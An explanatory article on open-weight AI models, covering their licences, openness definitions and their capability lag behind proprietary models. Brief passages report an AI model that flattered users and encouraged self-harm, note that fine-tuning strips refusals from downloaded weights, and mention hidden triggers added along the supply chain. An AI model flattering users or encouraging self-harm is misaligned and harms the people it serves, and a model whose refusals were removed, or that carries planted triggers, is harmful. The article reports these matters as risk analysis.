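# Open-weight AI models from France, India and elsewhere: how close they are to proprietary models, and who answers for their use

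## What it means to publish a model's weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Mistral in France, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, Sarvam AI in India and Meta in the United States have all published such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own or their partners' computers and sell access to the models, which makes them proprietary, or closed. Whether the weights are published determines who can change a model and whether anyone can still switch it off.

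### Weights, training and the two parameter counts

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by, and they contain everything it has learned. The model's architecture, its published design, sets the order of the operations, and a programmer can write it in a fairly short file of code.

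A model's weights start out random. In training, the developer's software runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes mostly from these later stages. That tendency is therefore in the weights too, and anyone who has the weights can train them further.

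Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (2026) reports that Mistral trained its largest model, Mistral Large 4, for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic. The finished model runs on eight, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the training and needs only eight GPUs to run the model.

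Mistral describes Large 4 as a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights. In a "dense" model, every weight is used to compute every token. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its designers split part of the network's layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and added a small router that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run. The layer computes the sum of g_i(x) × E_i(x) over those experts, where E_i(x) is the output of expert i for token x and g_i(x) is the router's score for that expert.

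The two counts therefore measure different costs. Each active weight takes about one multiplication and one addition per token, so Large 4 needs roughly 100 billion operations for a token where a dense model of the same size would need 2 trillion. But the next token may go to other experts, so all trillion weights have to sit in memory. At 16 bits per weight that is about 2,000 gigabytes; at 4 bits, about 500. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version runs on four GPUs. (Some accounts give 52 billion active parameters. As KIberblick explains, that figure adds the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back.)

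Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Very few people own a machine that can hold it in memory. Small open-weight models run on a laptop, but most people who use the biggest ones probably do so on a company's servers.

### What a developer can do through an API and after a download

A proprietary developer usually offers its model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets the answer back, so every request passes through machines the developer controls. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains, this lets the developer check who its customers are, scan their requests for signs of misuse and enforce its rules, if necessary by closing an account.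 The developer can also filter out dangerous requests or answers, and fix a fault for everyone at once. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

None of this works reliably once someone has downloaded the model. It runs on their machine, so the developer has no requests to scan and no account to close. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the person running the model can leave it out. Trained refusals remain in the downloaded weights, but fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can remove them. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for that purpose.

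A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make users install later safety fixes. Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 might make cyberattacks easier, and said it would tighten the safeguards over the following months. KIberblick points out that people who run their own copy will get them only if they install a new version. Someone who wants help with an attack has no reason to install one.

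An API gives a developer only partial control over how its model is used. Users talk proprietary models out of their refusals too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that API providers see little of what their customers finally do with the answers. Some control remains after the weights are released, and Tse and colleagues describe it as moving downstream, from the developer to whoever runs the model. A cloud company that serves Kimi K3 to thousands of customers can scan requests and close accounts just as Moonshot can, but it decides for itself whether to do so. A group with enough hardware to run the model privately avoids the controls of both companies.

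### Why nobody can take a release back

A weights file is ordinary data. Copying it costs almost nothing, and every copy works as well as the original and keeps working without any contact with the developer.

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that the company requires before a release. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites that host such files. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*, nobody can now effectively remove it from the internet. The team had released the largest version under a licence that lets anyone redistribute it, so the people who uploaded it again were probably within their rights.

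Published weights become harder to recall over time because the copies multiply. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it has no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing existing copies.

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a proprietary model's weights at any later date but cannot take them back afterwards. This gives developers a reason to begin with an API, as they did with the two largest releases described here. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. Mistral ran a preview of Large 4 from 6 October and released the weights on 29 October, after further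 training. These intervals of 11 and 23 days left little time to discover a fault before the weights were published.

But this permanence is what attracts many users. Mistral retired its Large 2 model from its own service in March 2025, but its page for the model still links to the weights. A customer with a copy could keep running the model. A business that builds on a proprietary model can't do that once the developer withdraws it.

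### The chain from developer to user

WizardLM 2 also shows how many parties can stand between the company that trains a model and the person who uses it. Mistral, the original developer, trained and published a model called Mixtral 8x22B. Microsoft, a downstream modifier, fine-tuned Mixtral into WizardLM 2. Hugging Face and GitHub were the hosting sites. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes the role of an inference provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. OctoAI had the model running almost at once under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so customers could not have guessed from the name that Microsoft had made the model or withdrawn it. A business that built a chatbot on OctoAI's service would have been the deployer, and the person typing into the chatbot the user. Mistral had released Mixtral under a permissive licence,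 so none of them had to sign anything with Mistral.

Chains like this often cross borders. Casper and colleagues warn that any party along the way can introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden triggers, and that it becomes harder to establish who is accountable for harm.

One company often has several roles. Moonshot develops Kimi K3 and also sells access to it, in competition with other providers. When the weights came out, Willison counted seven of them on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to providers. Providers can add their own rules. Databricks, an American data company, forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build competing AI systems. Moonshot's licence for K3 contains no such ban, so a company that downloads the weights is freer than one that uses the model through Databricks.

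### Open-weight and open-source

Many people call any downloadable model open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a stricter test for AI in October 2024. Under its Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must also publish what people need in order to exercise those freedoms:

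- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

An open-weight release may contain little more than the model's parameters. These are enough to run and fine-tune the model, but not to find out what data it was trained on.

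*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release all their training data. In it, the Open Source Initiative defends this by citing medical AI, where developers can lawfully train on records that they are not allowed to share. Critics wanted all training data published, but the Initiative answered that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The Initiative stressed that these results were not certifications.

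This definition requires a release to include every element it lists, so Tse and colleagues seem to misread it when they cite it as treating openness as a spectrum. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* welcomed the definition because it gives a yes-or-no answer. Releases that don't meet it can still be ranked by how much they disclose.

Some companies use the word "open" loosely. The weights of Mistral Large 3, a model from December 2025, are on Hugging Face under a permissive licence, but the European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found no training code and no information about the training data. Microsoft nevertheless advertised the model as "fully open", and Mistral (2025) spoke of "open-sourcing our models". Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the Index, called this "open-washing" and argued that without documented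 data nobody can properly evaluate a model's performance or test whether it complies with rules. Moonshot is more careful and, as Willison notes, consistently calls Kimi K3 "open weight".

### Licences

Weights come with a licence, a legal document that sets out what the developer permits. The licence does not technically restrict use, so the model runs just as well for someone who ignores the terms.

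Permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, come from ordinary software. They let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the model, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0.

Mistral's licence for Large 4 and Moonshot's for Kimi K3 are both permissive, but each includes a commercial condition aimed at inference providers. Moonshot defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to the model in a way that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform exceeds it. KIberblick explains that Mistral sets no threshold. Mistral's licence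 uses the same phrase about meaningful control over inputs but doesn't define it, so a company whose customers can prompt the model very freely cannot be sure whether the condition applies to it.

The motive is fairly plain. Training is expensive, and under a permissive licence other companies can host the model and keep the revenue.

Other licences restrict how the model may be used. The Mistral Research License, which covers Large 2, requires companies to ask Mistral's permission for any use it does not expressly authorise, and Mistral may refuse at its sole discretion. Meta's licence for Llama 2 permitted most commercial use but prohibited certain applications, including weapons development.

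| Licence | Run the model in-house | Build it into a product | Sell access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Mistral Large 3) | Free | Free | Free |
| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight (Large 4) | Free | Free, except for companies that also sell model hosting | Agreement with Mistral |
| Kimi K3 License | Free | Free for most; very large products must display the name "Kimi K3" | Agreement with Moonshot above $20 million in yearly revenue |
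| Mistral Research License (Large 2) | Research only | Permission from Mistral | Permission from Mistral |

Of these, only Apache 2.0 is compatible with the Open Source Initiative's first freedom, use for any purpose without asking.

### From Llama to the trillion-parameter releases

Researchers had shared model weights for years before the practice drew wide attention. In February 2023, Meta announced Llama, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone posted the files publicly. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for download for both research and commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence.

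Mistral, founded in spring 2023, released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0 that September and followed it in December with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model under the same license. The company limited Large 2 to research use in 2024, returned to Apache 2.0 for Large 3, and added the hosting condition with Large 4.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's tests, its results in mathematics and programming roughly matched those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest proprietary models. Outside researchers could now study the internal workings of a model close to the frontier, and Casper and colleagues credit the release with making such independent safety research possible. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, whose licence required only that very large products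 display the model's name.

The 2026 releases were bigger and came with more conditions. Kimi K3, released in July, has 400 times as many parameters as Mistral 7B. In October, Mistral released Large 4, the largest model it had built. But Large 4 scored below the best Chinese open-weight models on a broad independent index, and far below the best proprietary ones.

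## How far open-weight models trail proprietary ones

On most general measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 performed about as well as the best proprietary models had three to seven months earlier. This delay, called the capability lag, was longer on tests with secret questions, at roughly eight to ten months in spring 2026. Analysts disagree about the length of the lag mainly because they choose different tests, but also because they use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

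### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as the percentage of mathematics problems that a model solves. It distinguishes between models only within a limited range of ability, because early models all fail a very hard test and recent models all pass an easy one. Testers also rarely run all models on the same benchmarks, so nobody can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one from raw scores.

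Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. At its core is a formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and the curve flattens near 0% and 100%.

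The slope, α_b, sets how sharply the score rises around the midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level much better but is less useful for models far above or below it.

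Using only models' benchmark scores, Epoch's software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing those scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test through other models that took both tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built the first version from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

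Epoch fixes the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has to choose reference values because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. Only differences between models are therefore meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

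The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but defend as the simplest thing to try. It predicts most scores fairly well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. So an open-weight model with the same ECI as a proprietary one may still be clearly worse at a particular job.

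### Points and months

Analysts measure the gap either as the difference in points on a given date or as the number of months open-weight models take to match a proprietary model's score. Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI, which had the highest ECI of any open-weight model when it came out on 20 April 2026, illustrates both measures.

In the table Epoch AI published in May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. The first proprietary model to reach that score was apparently Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. That puts Kimi K2.6 153 days, or about five months, behind. Epoch AI's fuller data from 1 September support this. In those data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.00 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.06, while the best earlier proprietary model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.29.

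The gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. On the day Kimi K2.6 was released, it was about 7.5 points below the best proprietary model in the September data. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points. The lag in months did not change, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first model to have passed Kimi K2.6's level.

But the scores are estimates. In May, the 90% interval for Kimi K2.6, the range that probably contains its true score, ran from 148.44 to 159.28. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the lag could have been eight months or more. The top is above the scores of all proprietary models then on sale, so there could also have been no lag. By September the interval had narrowed to between 149.37 and 152.57, which put the lag at between five and a little over eight months.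 This estimate of the lag is still rough because it treats the proprietary models' scores as exact.

The lag in months is especially erratic when proprietary models are improving slowly. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 125.34 in the September data, just under the 126.19 of GPT-4 from March 2023, so its lag was almost 15 months. Less than seven weeks later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 3.6 points more. The first proprietary model to score at least as high was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one month old. The measured lag therefore fell by about 14 months in seven weeks, which exaggerates the progress of open-weight developers. The best proprietary score had risen by less than four points since GPT-4, so a small improvement was enough to pass more than a year of releases.

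### Epoch's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed proprietary ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated a gap of four months, or 8 points, for the year so far, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

For its May estimate, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI on each day of the period and looked for the most recent date on which the best proprietary model was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up.

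This rule is lenient because a model can qualify even if it is probably worse, and noisier data makes it easier to qualify. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The longer figure is supported by the pace of the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at a given date. Epoch found that the best ECI had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points takes almost seven months to cover.

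The lag averaged over every day also tends to be longer than the lag on the day of a release, because the lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out and almost seven months behind by mid-June, when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook it.

The lag differs on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models look at 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and in September 2026 open-weight models were about seven months behind. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, while AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found four to seven months.

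These estimates are for the best open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Epoch also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but this doesn't measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, since some Chinese models are proprietary and some American ones are open-weight.

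For many users, the length of the tasks a model can handle matters more than how many months it trails. The evaluator METR measures this as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half its attempts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of about 4.4 months, which means proprietary models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the best proprietary model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the best open-weight model has one of about seven, and someone whose tasks take an hour may not notice the difference.

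### Public tests and private tests

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, and often the answers. Developers may train on them by accident if they don't filter them out of the training data, or deliberately build practice tasks that closely resemble them. A private benchmark makes both harder because the evaluator doesn't publish the questions.

An analyst can measure how far open-weight models trail by setting score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and counting the months between the first proprietary model and the first open-weight model to pass each threshold. Across about 110 such pairs of models on 17 benchmarks, the lag in spring 2026 was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

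The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks. Epoch considers this plausible and warns that its estimates may understate the gap. The ECI mixes public and private benchmarks, so this tuning would somewhat inflate open-weight models' scores.

Still, there are several reasons why the private figure could be too high:

- Evaluators don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's own servers, so they often run its model through another provider. That provider's software may have faults that lower the score slightly.
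- Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and evaluators have to send ARC-AGI questions to proprietary models through the developers' APIs. If this raised any scores, it raised those of proprietary models.
- Evaluators usually test more proprietary models than open-weight ones, which gives the proprietary side more chances of a lucky early score.
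- The private tests also cover different subjects. All three of the benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were private, so part of the difference may come from the subject.

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month gap is a reason not to read too much into the split, because METR's tasks count among the private tests. However, Mozilla fitted trend lines rather than counting the time between individual models.

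The gap seems larger in daily work than public tests show. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) built their own set of benchmarks for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large release, scored higher on it than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for their own work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this largely to benchmarks being a poor substitute for real work, and partly to Anthropic's better tools around the model. This is one firm's preference, but it is more believable because it goes against the firm's own test result.

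### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes another widely used general score, the Intelligence Index. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla notes that on 1 September, proprietary models held the top four places and open-weight models the next four.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used this index to calculate a lag for each of the 23 open-weight models that had beaten every earlier one. The rule is the strict one from the Kimi K2.6 example: find the earliest proprietary model with at least the same score. Applying it to Epoch's September data as well gives a direct comparison of the two indexes.

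| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

The models and the rule are the same, so the differences come from the scores. Noise alone cannot explain differences this large. At the top of its 90% interval on the ECI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would still have been about five months behind. Between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, open-weight models caught up a great deal on the Intelligence Index but fell further behind on the ECI.

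The choice of tests probably explains much of this. The version of the Intelligence Index that yaroslavvb used scores all models, old and new, on benchmarks that are hard for today's models. Models from 2023 all score near the bottom, where their order is partly due to chance, so the early lags are less reliable.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that the lag of open-weight models behind proprietary ones on the headline index had shrunk steadily since summer 2024. But the average lag across all 18 benchmarks and indexes available from Artificial Analysis stayed just under five months throughout. Dborin adds that much of the improvement in models had been in coding. An index that gives more weight to the fields where open-weight models have improved most will show a closing gap, even if the average gap across fields stays the same.

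### Models still inside the laboratories

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Proprietary developers sometimes hold back their strongest models because of safety, cost or competition, and Epoch gives this as a second reason its figures may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited 114 days before releasing Fable.

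Open-weight developers also test their models before release, so these delays should not be added to the lag in full. But if they hold models back for less time than proprietary developers do, they trail by more in what they can build than in what they release. The lag between releases matters to a business choosing a model, because it can only buy what is on sale. A government that wants to know how soon a new ability will become freely available should count from the day a laboratory first had it.

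The date chosen for the open-weight model makes a smaller difference. Epoch dates Kimi K3 from the day Moonshot began selling access, 11 days before it released the weights.

### Whether the gap is closing

Analysts can date a lag to its start or its end. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same benchmark thresholds 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Those 4.3 months are the gap as of September 2024 if measured forwards from o1-preview, or as of January 2025 if measured backwards from R1.

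Nobody can yet measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's best models, which is what people usually want to know. An analyst who measures forwards from each proprietary model's release can count only the gaps that have already closed. For recent releases those gaps are necessarily short, so the lag will seem to be shrinking whether it is or not. Epoch, yaroslavvb and the comparison of 17 benchmarks all measure backwards from open-weight models, which avoids this error but may miss a recent acceleration by proprietary developers.

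The table below applies the strict rule to some of the open-weight models that led the ECI when they came out, again using Epoch's September data.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First proprietary model at or above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini | 6.7 months |
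| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |

On this evidence, the gap shrank during 2024, was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and widened over the rest of that year. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap also began to widen at that point and kept growing until spring 2026, on both public and private tests. Since those two sets of tests share no benchmarks, the turn is probably real. In 2026 the lag has risen and fallen with no clear trend. Differences of a month or two mean little here, because the 90% interval for Kimi K3's lag runs from just under three months to seven.

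Cloutier and colleagues see more regular progress. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. A proprietary developer opens each era with a breakthrough, and other developers then work out how it was done. Open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match the first proprietary model of the reasoning era. They needed 4.8 months in the era of agents, which began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that this lag halves with every era.

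The idea of cycles fits the data well, but the halving is based on three cases and depends on when each era is taken to begin. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the firm's own tests. The method is also designed to measure how quickly open-weight models match the first model of an era, and by then proprietary developers have usually released several better ones.

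Kimi K3 revived the argument over the size of the gap in July 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, judged that it had cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, was less impressed and pointed out that its preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Both can be right, because when a trend advances in steps, each step looks like a breakthrough at the time.

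The gap widened over the following months, which supports the more cautious reading. On 1 September, Kimi K3 was five points behind the leading proprietary model on the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were higher still. That left Kimi K3 about nine points or more behind these models.

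Dborin had extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and predicted, half in jest, that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

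## Open-weight models from France, India and other countries

In early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the only open-weight model that came close to the best proprietary models on a wide range of tasks. France's Mistral Large 4 was one of the strongest open-weight models for coding but far from the frontier. India's Sarvam AI trains its main model to do well in Indian languages and compares it with the small, cheap models that proprietary developers sell for routine work.

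### France

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, reads text and images, and can take in a million tokens at a time. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens on its own service. Under the model's licence, companies need an agreement with Mistral to sell access to it.

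Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, mainly because of two benchmarks. In FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, a model changes a real open-source project, and graders decide whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The table shows the scores Mistral published for both, along with the Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and patch security flaws. The Terminal-Bench and Cyber Index scores come from Artificial Analysis.

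| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 19.7% | 41% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 19.3% | 31% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 17.8% | 40% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 17.3% | 21% | 41% |
| Beam 1.0 (United States) | 2.9% | 3% | 34% |

Large 4's leads in coding are small. It is 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode, or about half a task out of 132, and one point ahead of GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench. Large 4 scored 48% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, effectively tying with GLM-5.3, but it used 47% fewer tokens per task and so needed less computation.

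The lead over DeepSeek may also depend on how the test is set up. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran FrontierCode 2.0 with its own software, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, almost nine points more than in Mistral's chart. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's proprietary model, came first with 46%.

Mistral's charts also left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot already sold through its API but had not yet released for download. Artificial Analysis measured it at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The set-up differed from the one in Mistral's chart, but that can hardly explain a 26-point lead, since the older Kimi K3 scored lower in Artificial Analysis's set-up (13%) than in Mistral's chart (21%). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so Large 4 probably led the downloadable models on Terminal-Bench for six days.

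Mistral also published the results of a comparison by Surge Code, in which human graders chose the better of two models' answers to the same coding request without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 on 64% of requests, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%. They preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78%. This is good evidence that Large 4 was competitive with the open-weight models of October and clearly worse than the best proprietary one.

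Mistral says in its release summary that Large 4 also leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security, but its own chart shows DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) ahead on the Cyber Index. Large 4 does better on CyberGym-E2E, the part of that index in which models find and repair memory errors in C and C++ programs. Stanciuc reports that it tied with MiMo there at 79%.

On general ability, Large 4 is further behind. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the October preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. That was the best result for any model from outside the United States and China, but models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

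On 27 October, Artificial Analysis published version 5 of the index, in which 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or private answers. The preview's score fell to 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The released version of Large 4 had three more weeks of training, which raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%. But Terminal-Bench makes up only a tenth of the index, so the gain adds little more than one point.

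### India

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company founded in 2023, released Sarvam-105B in early 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 105 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Large 4, and 10.3 billion of them are active. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* compares it with three open-weight models of similar size.

| Benchmark | Sarvam-105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Next-80B |
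|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (customer service with tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Sarvam-105B performs about as well as the other three models here, except at repairing real software. But those models came out between July and September 2025, so they were about half a year old when it matched them. Sarvam was further behind the larger proprietary models of spring 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 68.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 66.6.

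Sarvam released an upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026. The company places it in the "Flash-Lite" class, named after a line of small Google models. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, cites figures posted by a user on X, in which the model averaged 73.9 on eight benchmarks for conversational agents, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). According to the model card, the results come from Sarvam's internal testing.

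If the figures are right, Sarvam has matched a current proprietary model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on conversational tasks, which is an achievement for a company of its size. That doesn't put Sarvam near the frontier, because Flash-Lite is designed to be cheap and Google sells much stronger models.

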